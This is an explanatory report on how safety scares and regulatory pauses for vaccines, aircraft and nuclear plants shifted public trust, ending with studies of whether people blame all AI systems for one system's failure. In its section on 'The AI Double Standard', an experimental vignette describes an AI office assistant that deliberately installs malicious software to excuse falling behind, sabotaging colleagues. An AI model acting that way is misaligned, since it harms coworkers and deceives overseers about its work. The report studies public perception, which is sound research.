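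Officials acted partly to protect trust. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) draws on committee transcripts and interviews with six former officials and advisers. It found that officials worried about confidence in vaccination as a whole because several unrelated vaccine controversies were under way. Defenders of American vaccine safety now regularly cite the vaccine's withdrawal as evidence that the system works.

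The best evidence on whether people accepted the next vaccine comes from doctors. *A qualitative assessment of factors influencing acceptance of a new rotavirus vaccine* (Patel, Janssen and colleagues, 2007) reports interviews with ten doctors and focus groups with 57 women who expected to have a child, conducted just after Merck's rival vaccine, RotaTeq, received its licence in 2006. All the doctors remembered RotaShield, and all said they would recommend RotaTeq if the official advisory committee and their professional bodies did. The women were less keen. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not get") to 7 ("definitely get"), 35% chose 5 or higher and 29% chose 1 or 2, even though the researchers had recruited only women who planned to accept routine vaccines. Many had never heard of rotavirus, so their doubts probably had more to do with the unfamiliarity of the vaccine and the disease than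 with memories of RotaShield. Most said they would follow their doctor's advice.

Doctors had good reason to feel reassured, because Merck had designed RotaTeq's main trial around intussusception, the side effect that led to RotaShield's withdrawal. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. The trial needed at least 60,000 babies, half of them vaccinated, and the designers expected about eight cases of intussusception by chance, four in each group. A vaccine as risky as RotaShield would add only about three cases to the vaccinated group, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. The monitors therefore also looked separately at the first week after each dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's risks triggered an early stop 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 6% for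 a harmless vaccine.

The real trial enrolled about 70,000 babies in 11 countries and found no increase in risk. GSK tested its own vaccine, Rotarix, in more than 60,000 babies. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that later monitoring in several countries did find a risk from the new vaccines, of about one to six cases per 100,000 babies. This time the vaccines stayed on the market. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update* reports that by 2018, 74 countries used Rotarix in their national programmes, 14 used RotaTeq and nine used both.

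RotaShield therefore supports the case for visible caution, at least in the United States, but that caution harmed poorer countries. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, note that rotavirus was killing about 500,000 small children a year in Africa and Asia, where a one-in-10,000 risk would have been well worth taking. Replacement vaccines arrived seven years after RotaShield left the market. Vaccines reach poor countries slowly, so RotaShield could not have saved most of the children who died in between, but officials had foreseen that an American withdrawal would make the vaccine hard to use elsewhere.

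### Dengvaxia

The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia led to the largest measured fall in confidence of any case here. The Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren in April 2016. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could make dengue worse in people who had not been infected before vaccination, and the government suspended the programme. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

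Most of those children stood to benefit. The WHO estimated that over five years the vaccine would cause about two cases of severe dengue per 1,000 children who had never had the disease, and prevent about four per 1,000 children who had. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of the target group had already had dengue. At 80%, vaccinating 1,000 children would prevent about 3.2 severe cases (800 × 0.004) and cause about 0.4 (200 × 0.002). But parents did not know which group their child was in. When a vaccinated child fell ill, nobody could easily tell whether the vaccine had caused the illness or failed to prevent it, and many people assumed the vaccine was the cause.

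Heidi Larson and colleagues had already surveyed Filipinos about vaccines in 2015 and asked 1,500 people the same questions in 2018. LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy* gives the shares who strongly agreed with each statement:

| Statement | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | 93% | 32% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% |

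These falls overstate how many people turned against vaccines, because they would include anyone who moved from "strongly agree" to "tend to agree". But behaviour changed too. According to a timeline on TechNet-21, some parents in Zamboanga refused in January 2018 to let the health department give their children deworming medicine, which has nothing to do with dengue or vaccines. According to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, vaccination rates in general fell sharply, which helped measles and polio spread, though confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020.

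The Philippine case is the strongest evidence for the critics because distrust spread to other products from the same authority. It is less clear whether suspending the vaccine caused that distrust. Other countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by changing their guidelines and labels, but few had given the vaccine to so many children. In the Philippines, the Public Attorney's Office carried out autopsies on vaccinated children and sued former health officials. In February 2018, an expert panel reported finding no direct link between the vaccine and the deaths it had reviewed, but by then the dispute was political. Larson called the announcement "a spark" in a country that already had serious political tensions.

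### Japan's temporary suspension

Japan's government suspended its recommendation of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine in 2013, although its own experts had found no danger. HPV is the main cause of cervical cancer, and 70% to 80% of eligible girls had been getting the vaccine before that year. In March 2013 a newspaper reported that a girl had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after vaccination, and a victims' group formed. The government added the vaccine to the national programme in April, and its safety committee found no warning sign in May. In June the same committee suspended the "proactive" recommendation, under which local authorities urged families to get their daughters vaccinated.

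Although the vaccine remained free and available, coverage fell below 1% within a year, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026). That December, the committee concluded that the vaccine had not caused the symptoms and came close to restoring the recommendation. It backed down after one newspaper headline said that it had dismissed the symptoms as "All in Their Head". The same thing happened repeatedly for years. The government did not resume the recommendation until April 2022, and coverage had reached only 39% by 2024. According to models, the lost vaccinations will lead to about 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

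Denmark and Ireland had similar scares, with hostile television documentaries and groups of worried parents, but their governments kept recommending the vaccine. Coverage fell to 47% in Denmark and 55% in Ireland in 2016, then recovered to 89% and 73% by 2024 after cancer charities and health agencies ran joint campaigns. The comparison suggests that Japan's suspension made a bad scare much worse. However, a scare can evidently destroy uptake even without a suspension. Colombia kept its programme going, but coverage fell from above 90% to 6% after hundreds of schoolgirls fell ill with what investigators judged to be a psychological reaction. By 2024 it had recovered to 60%, well above Japan's level.

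France's health minister also announced a temporary suspension in 1998, stopping hepatitis B vaccination in schools while experts looked into a possible link with multiple sclerosis. They found none, but school vaccination never resumed. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* estimates that in 2015 only 8.9% of people in France and 8.9% in Japan strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, among the lowest figures in the world. Neither country has a comparable figure from before its suspension, so distrust may have led to the suspensions as well as resulted from them. People in Japan still followed some of their health ministry's later recommendations; about four in five, for example, had had two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by early 2022.

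### What the 2021 pauses did

In March 2021 most European countries stopped using the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients, no more than it would expect in the general population, but doctors worried about a rare and unusually severe type of clot. On 18 March the agency said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed using the vaccine within days.

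In *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, Jain and Lorgelly (2022) compared the change in uptake in 19 countries that paused the vaccine with the change in nine that did not, adjusting for how many doses each country had. First-dose uptake of all COVID-19 vaccines was 0.5 percentage points lower where governments had paused, which could easily be chance. However, the P-value of 0.86 implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points lower to 5 points higher. The comparison could also have hidden an effect, because people in countries that did not pause heard about the pauses in neighbouring countries. And vaccines were scarce that spring, so a country could use every dose it had even if many people were no longer willing to be vaccinated.

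De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, surveyed the Dutch public just before and just after the suspension. Willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine did not change significantly, and trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale. People were much less willing to have AstraZeneca's vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general.

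In and around Luxembourg, willingness to take the vaccine was falling steeply until the EMA's statement. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compared online survey responses from shortly before and after the statement, and estimated that willingness jumped from 33% to 82%. The estimate is based on about 130 volunteers, and the increase could be anywhere from 21 to 83 percentage points, so the true effect was probably smaller. The result still suggests that people listen when a regulator gives a clear verdict, as they seem to have done after polio vaccination was halted in 1955.

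The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson (J&J) vaccine on 13 April 2021, after six of about 6.8 million recipients developed a rare brain clot. Vaccination slowed at about the same time, and many people blamed the pause. Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, estimates that the pause led to 11 million fewer Americans getting a first dose by mid-June and up to 500 more COVID-19 deaths. The loss affected all manufacturers, as critics of pauses would predict.

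Even without the pause, vaccination was bound to slow down as the keenest people got their doses. Suppose 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant. If 20 of the willing ones get vaccinated, 60 of the remaining 80 are hesitant, so the share rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, found that hesitancy among unvaccinated Americans was already rising by 0.7 points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then levelled off.

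Interviewing the same people twice avoids this problem. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that 1,143 unvaccinated people surveyed again a few days into the pause had stable or slightly more favourable attitudes. In *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (2022), Hsieh, Rak and colleagues also found no change in the national trend, but people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety.

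Kohler's estimate depends on how quickly vaccination would have slowed without the pause, which nobody can observe. The surveys suggest that a loss of 11 million is too high, but they don't rule out a smaller one, because people can intend to get vaccinated and keep putting it off. J&J's own vaccine never recovered. Only 14% of unvaccinated people in Salmon and colleagues' survey preferred it, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

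### Who gains trust from a pause, and who loses it

Salmon and colleagues also described the J&J pause to people and asked how it affected their trust in vaccine safety monitoring. About 34% said it increased their trust, 26% said it reduced their trust, and 40% said it made no difference. The answers depended heavily on what people already thought of the CDC.

| Effect on trust in safety monitoring | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
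|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Reduced it | 13.3% | 51.6% |

The pause produced a net gain of 33 points in one group and a net loss of 33 points in the other. If these answers are accurate, a pause wins over more people than it puts off when more than about half the public already trusts the agency. This threshold is rough because people are not very good at reporting why their opinions changed, and only about 5% of those who saw the invitation took the survey. Still, it helps to explain how both sides of the debate can point to real examples. It also means that a regulator that has recently lost public trust may gain the least from a pause, even though it has the greatest need to show that it is being careful.

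Willingness to use a product can also fall while trust in the authorities rises. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments that Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. The university argues that this trust will matter when people need another dose or face the next health crisis. That seems plausible, but the experiments tested messages rather than an actual pause in a vaccine's use, and the researchers could not follow people until the next crisis.

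PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reviewed 12 studies and found that the pauses had little or no effect on COVID-19 vaccination in general, but it found too little research on trust in regulators to draw a conclusion. More than four in five adults in the European Union still followed their health authorities' recommendation and finished a first course of vaccination by early 2022, although vaccine passes and mandates pushed some of them to do so.

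A pause can also cause deaths even if it has no effect on trust, because people go without the product. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (2021) modelled the AstraZeneca suspension in France and Italy and concluded that the benefits of continuing to vaccinate greatly outweighed the risk of clots. The model assumed that no other vaccine was available, which was wrong for those two countries but nearly true in South Africa, which was relying on the J&J vaccine to protect its health workers. South Africa followed the American pause in April 2021 and stopped vaccinating them for two weeks, just as its third wave of infections was beginning.

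## Did accidents affect trust in aviation and in nuclear power differently?

Accidents did much more lasting damage to support for nuclear power than to people's willingness to fly, although both industries operate under strict safety rules. The share of Americans who wanted more reactors fell from 61% in 1976 to 19% in 1986, while air travel kept growing for decades despite crashes.

The comparison is uneven because people choose whether to fly, while polls about reactors measure what people think the country should build. Few people choose where their electricity comes from. The nuclear share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1980 to about 19% in 1990, as utilities finished reactors they had started earlier.

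### The collision behind the Federal Aviation Act

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, so each crew had to spot the other. Congress paid for more radar and controllers but reorganised the system only after two collisions between airliners and military jets killed 61 people within a month in spring 1958. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August. It created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and put it in charge of airspace that civil and military authorities had managed separately. The delay fits Kingdon's remark that people may dismiss one disaster as a fluke until another follows.

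American airlines carried about four times as many passengers in 1970 as in 1955. Jets and cheaper fares explain much of that growth, so it doesn't prove that the new law reassured anyone. But the collisions clearly did not deter many people for long.

### Separating causes from blame

The 1958 Act left crash investigation to a body separate from the new regulator, so the regulator does not investigate its own mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes since 1967. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not decide who is liable. American law also stops lawyers from using the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a claim for damages. Courts and prosecutors can still punish people, but in separate proceedings.

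Nohrstedt worried that blame would lead people to hide what they know, and the separation gives them less reason to do so. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme that applies the same idea to near misses, and the FAA usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. But the board can only recommend changes, and the FAA can refuse them.

### The 737 MAX

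The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a useful test of how well an industry's safety record protects it, although they were not early failures. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software reacted to one faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

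The FAA had delegated many of its safety checks to Boeing employees, as the law allowed, partly because it had too few engineers. It also grounded the 737 Max later than China and the European Union did. Critics could therefore accuse the FAA of complicity, as they had accused the FDA over Vioxx. One pilot told MPR News that "trust but verify" had become "show me". The outlet's *737 Max scandal cuts Boeing's once rock-solid image* (2019) also reports that Boeing officials had known of flaws before the crashes and appeared to have played down safety concerns.

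In December 2020, Congress passed a certification law that let delegation continue but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who carry out delegated checks. The law also protected those employees from interference by their employer and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. It set a two-year deadline, after which new airliners would need a more modern cockpit alert system. When the deadline came, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

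The crashes had little visible effect on flying in general. In an Ipsos (2019) poll taken about seven weeks after the second crash, 57% of Americans said they put the ticket price first when booking a flight, while 3% put the aircraft's maker or model first. Half thought airlines put profits before safety, but Global News reported that the figure had been nearly the same in April 2018, before either crash. U.S. airlines carried about 925 million passengers in 2019, then a record, although the MAX was grounded for most of the year.

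People were much warier of the aircraft itself. Ipsos (2020) questioned 1,005 Americans in December 2020, as the MAX was returning to service:

| | Likely | Unlikely | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fly on a MAX now | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| Would fly on one after it had been back for six months | 37% | 45% | 18% |

In the same poll, 53% had at least a little confidence that the FAA puts safety first when it approves an aircraft, and 31% had not much or none. Without a matching figure from before the crashes, we can't tell how much trust the FAA had lost.

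Fewer people probably avoided the MAX than said they were reluctant to fly on it, since few passengers check which aircraft they are on. A travel expert told Fortune (2020) that the pandemic had also drawn attention away from the aircraft's history. Another said he would fly on it without hesitation because regulators around the world had examined it so closely. That is the reaction supporters of strict rules hope for, but he was one frequent traveller, and 23% of people in the Ipsos poll had never heard of the crashes.

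### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, at first said the public was in no danger, but within hours the state's lieutenant governor told reporters that the company had understated the problem. Two days later, officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The governor first told people nearby to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and small children to leave. NRC officials also mistakenly warned that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

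About 100,000 of the 650,000 residents of the area around Three Mile Island left after the accident, according to Time's *Atomic-age pioneers start their lives again*, though later estimates are closer to 140,000. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment. It found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as it was then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also concluded that the accident's main health effect had been mental stress.

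*Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed more than forty polls from the months after the accident. Majorities consistently accused the plant's operator of concealing the danger, but opinion of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was split, with 44% rating its performance positively and 41% negatively. Gallup found that 66% of Americans wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter regulations were in place, up from 40% in 1976. That share fell to 55% in 1980 and returned to 66% after Chernobyl.

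Support for new reactors fell less than the accident's reputation suggests. The series of polls in the table comes from ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011).

| Date of poll | Favour more US reactors | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% |
| 5 April 1979, a week after Three Mile Island | 52% | 42% |
| 15 April 1979 | 44% | 43% |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% |
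| April 1983 | 27% | 65% |
| January 1985 | 26% | 67% |
| May 1986, three weeks after Chernobyl | 19% | 78% |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% |
| April 2011, a month after Fukushima | 33% | 64% |

Support for nuclear power fell most steeply, by 20 points, between 1980 and 1983, when there was no major accident. A change of pollster may account for some of the drop. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that support held up in 1979 because Americans were worried about an energy crisis, and fell once that worry passed. Bisconti advises on how to promote nuclear power and so has an interest in playing down accidents, but the timing fits its explanation.

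Opposition to nuclear power was growing before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, a Harris poll found 56% of Americans against having a nuclear plant in their community. A poll that asked the same question shortly after the accident found almost no change. Gallup found that local opposition rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979. That rise looks like an effect of the accident only because Gallup did not ask the question in between.

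Opinion in other countries varied widely. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose substantially in Canada and Sweden, changed little in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, although 76% of French people considered the accident serious or catastrophic.

### An industry that polices itself

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its leaders later told the NRC that they had seen the need for it that April and May, well before the Kemeny report. They feared that one more accident anywhere could ruin every nuclear company, which gave each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants, compares their performance and spreads what it learns. Insurers also use its standards when setting premiums.

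INPO is voluntary, so its standards are not safety rules in the sense used here, but they can still be demanding. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair saying that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own. It also cites 1998 research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The NRC has handed INPO some of its oversight of training, which resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing. But Boeing's employees were checking their own company's product, while INPO's inspectors work for the whole industry.

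### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. It did not give a full account until late August. The following month, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one requiring governments to warn others of a radioactive release that could cross borders and the other arranging emergency help.

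The newsletter The Option Space, which studies such cases as possible models for AI treaties, attributes this speed largely to the IAEA. The agency already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and members on both sides of the Cold War. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects before the accident, so it had a proposal ready. But the conventions deal mainly with what happens after a radioactive release, and a binding treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994. Nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart to INPO, in 1989.

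*Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compares polls from 11 countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose in all of them after the Chernobyl accident, by about 30 points in Finland, Yugoslavia and Greece, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. The rise was larger where people received more radiation, with a correlation of 0.82, so dose accounts for about two thirds of the variation between countries. A year later, almost half of the increase remained. Hohenemser and Renn conclude that most people judged the threat fairly accurately. However, governments in the worst-affected countries also did more to protect people, and those measures may themselves have caused alarm.

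*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* followed a group of Dutch citizens from two months before the accident. Their attitudes toward nuclear energy were more hostile a month after the accident and softened over the next five months, but by the end of 1987 they were more hostile than at any earlier point in the study.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed only to a non-binding action plan.

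Governments responded differently to the 2011 Fukushima accident. Germany closed eight reactors that year and its last three in 2023. It had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and loosened it months before the accident, so its government could return to an existing plan. France and Britain kept nuclear power. Japan shut down all its reactors, replaced a regulator that had belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear energy, and began restarting reactors under stricter standards in 2015.

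American polls differ on the size of the effect. In the ABC News/Washington Post series, support for new reactors was 11 points lower than in 2008. In a Harris poll reported by PR News, support had fallen 8 points over three years to 41%, with 39% opposed.

### Support has recovered, but not because of the rules

Stricter rules did not quickly win back support. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) reports that 60% of Americans thought nuclear plants had become safer, yet support for nuclear power had fallen ten points in a decade, to 45%. One reason may be that a modest improvement in perceived safety changes few minds. In the 2011 ABC News/Washington Post poll, 84% of people who thought nuclear plants "very safe" favoured building more, compared with 33% of those who thought them "somewhat safe".

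U.S. support for nuclear power is high again. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* puts it at 61% in 2025, one point below the 2010 record. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports 77%, but its figures for and against add up to 100%, so undecided people apparently had to pick a side. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 53% still opposed a reactor in their area, down from 63% in 2001.

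Oversight of nuclear power is shrinking as support for it grows. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, and that its chair justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Yet only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Nuclear Newswire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports some progress in July.

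### Why the two industries fared differently

Personal familiarity probably helps aviation, because every safe landing gives passengers some evidence that flying is safe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency similarly finds more support for nuclear power in countries that already use it, but countries where people like nuclear power are more likely to build it. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 44% of Americans said they never flew for personal reasons even before the pandemic, so aviation does not depend on everyone flying regularly.

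Dread of radiation helps explain why an accident with no detectable health effects could cause so much alarm. Perko, Turcanu and Gennen (2012), in *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima*, cite research showing that the public accepted other disasters much more readily than Chernobyl. Dread explains changes in support for nuclear power less well. Radiation was no less frightening in France than in Sweden in 1979, and support in the United States has risen and fallen by tens of percentage points.

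Open investigation does not seem to be enough to maintain public trust. The Kemeny Commission was independent and blunt, yet support for new reactors dipped again when it reported. In the Harris polls, supporters led opponents by 19 points in August 1979, but opponents were ahead twice in October and November. By January, supporters led by 12 points. Aviation investigators publish equally critical reports, but they do so routinely and usually about one aircraft or airline, so readers have less reason to treat each report as a judgment on flying in general.

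Concealment damages trust but does not always change behaviour. Boeing's failure to disclose what it knew did not stop people flying. After Chernobyl, 63% of French people thought their government was not telling the truth, yet opposition to nuclear power rose less in France than in most of the other countries.

The cost of added rules affected reactor construction more than it affected public opinion. Rule changes after Three Mile Island made unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to build, and utilities cancelled many of them. But weak growth in electricity demand was already hurting the industry, and utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered between 1974 and the accident. An airline can spread the cost of a new rule over many flights, while a utility has to pay interest on an unfinished reactor before it earns any revenue.

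Organised opposition mattered too. Nuclear power had active opponents before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Birkland found that each side read the accident as support for its own case. No comparable movement campaigned to end air travel. But opposition groups do not guarantee a large swing in opinion. West Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and polls there barely changed after the accident.

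The availability of substitutes may matter as much as any of these. Coal, gas or solar power can replace nuclear electricity without most customers noticing, but no other form of transport can cross an ocean in a few hours. In polls after Three Mile Island, large majorities preferred coal or solar power to nuclear power, but nuclear power did better against expensive imported oil. The same pattern appears in Bisconti's 2026 survey, where 44% of people who considered energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

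## Do people blame all AI systems for the failure of one?

People tend to blame other AI systems when one fails, more than they blame other people when one person fails. In most experiments the difference is modest, and it disappeared when researchers told participants that the systems differ or that a person would make the final decision. AI seems closer to nuclear power than to aviation in this respect, so a careful developer can lose trust because of a careless one.

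### Benefit errors in Arkansas and Kentucky

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the main evidence, from 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Algorithmic transference is their term for people's tendency to generalise more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people.

One study used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, then cut this to 32 without explanation. Some of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and the others read that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36),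 which means a random participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 60% of the time.

The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a further study, participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored well generalised as much as those who scored badly. Ignorance of the technology therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect.

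Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as more alike than humans are. Psychologists have long found that we see outsiders as more alike than members of our own group, and AI systems are about as far outside the group as possible. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 and that of people doing it at 4.46. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in that study. But participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so the prediction could have influenced the rating.

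Two other studies tested the explanation more directly. In one, researchers told some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. In the other, they described a new algorithm that would only assist a person, who would make the final decision.

| What participants read | Another algorithm will err (1–7) | Another person will err (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
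| Unemployment benefits, nothing about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, told that the systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, person checks the algorithm | 4.30 | – |

The first result is good evidence for the explanation, because people who disliked algorithms in general would have expected the second algorithm to fail too. The result on human oversight is harder to interpret, because participants may still have assumed that the new algorithm would be as bad as the old one and trusted the person to catch its mistakes.

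These studies also lacked a comparison group that hadn't read about a failure, so they can't show how much the news changed people's minds. Some participants may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes. In several studies, the researchers reduced this problem by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong.

It is sometimes reasonable to generalise from one AI system's failure to others. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies buy or build their systems separately, so one system's failure reveals little about another. That is less true of products built on the same underlying model, which may share a fault. Officials should therefore check that the AI systems do differ before using that argument to limit the damage.

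Participants who read that a company had miscalculated the benefits rated the chance of another company doing the same at 4.21, compared with 5.14 for another algorithm. They mostly attributed the company's error to human decisions. An AI failure that the public sees as one company's negligence may therefore do less harm to the rest of the industry. Blaming companies may also be more likely to raise demand for rules, as discussed in earlier sections.

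### When the government is the one using AI

Failures of government AI can also make people less willing to apply for public services. Longoni and colleagues asked parents and expectant parents whether they would apply for family benefits, if they needed them, in a state that used an algorithm or a person to calculate the payments. On a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), the average was 3.97 after an algorithm's failure and 2.93 after a person's.

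The largest effect was on trust. Participants read that an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for a police department, then rated how much they would trust another department that used the same method. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the method was an algorithm and 4.02 when it was a person (d = 1.13). Participants' expectation that the second department would fail too accounted for only 0.36 points of that 1.5-point difference. Many may have disliked police leaving such decisions to an algorithm, whether or not it worked.

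*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British experiment that described the use of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. When the description stressed efficiency, trust in government rose but people felt less in control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the description stressed that officials might be unable to understand the AI's decisions or stop relying on it, or that citizens might be unable to challenge its decisions. A government that uses AI widely could therefore lose trust over the same technology it has to regulate, and after a failure it may look complicit, as the FDA did over Vioxx.

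### A chatbot that sabotages its colleagues

Some AI failures look more like misconduct than like mistakes such as miscalculating benefits. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with about 700 Americans each. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant. In one version, the assistant followed procedure. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to do wrong in various ways, such as breaking the law against orders.

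In the first experiment, participants rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. The misconduct damaged the reputation of both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. This time, misconduct by an AI lowered ratings of AIs in general, but misconduct by a human barely affected ratings of humans.

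| Group rated | Expected wrongdoing after normal behaviour (1–7) | After misconduct | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 0.9 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.7 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 0.8 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the published means, standard errors and group sizes. In the second experiment, the difference between the AI and human effects was clear but small by the usual measure (partial η² = 0.04, or about 4% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors).

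"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this, because even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans in general (4.15). They began with a better opinion of AIs, based on much less experience. Most people have met hundreds of others, so one more bad person should hardly change their view of humanity. Unlike the first experiment, the second also named the assistant, widened the group and asked everyone about both humans and AIs, so Manoli and colleagues can't tell which change protected humans from blame.

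The researchers excluded about 18% of recruits in each experiment for failing a check that asked whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The results therefore describe attentive readers, and many people read the news less attentively.

### Errors on easy tasks

People also generalise from one of an AI system's abilities to the others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This assumption is sensible for humans, since someone who can't count the letters in a common word probably can't summarise a long report either. But AI systems have failed at the first task while doing the second well.

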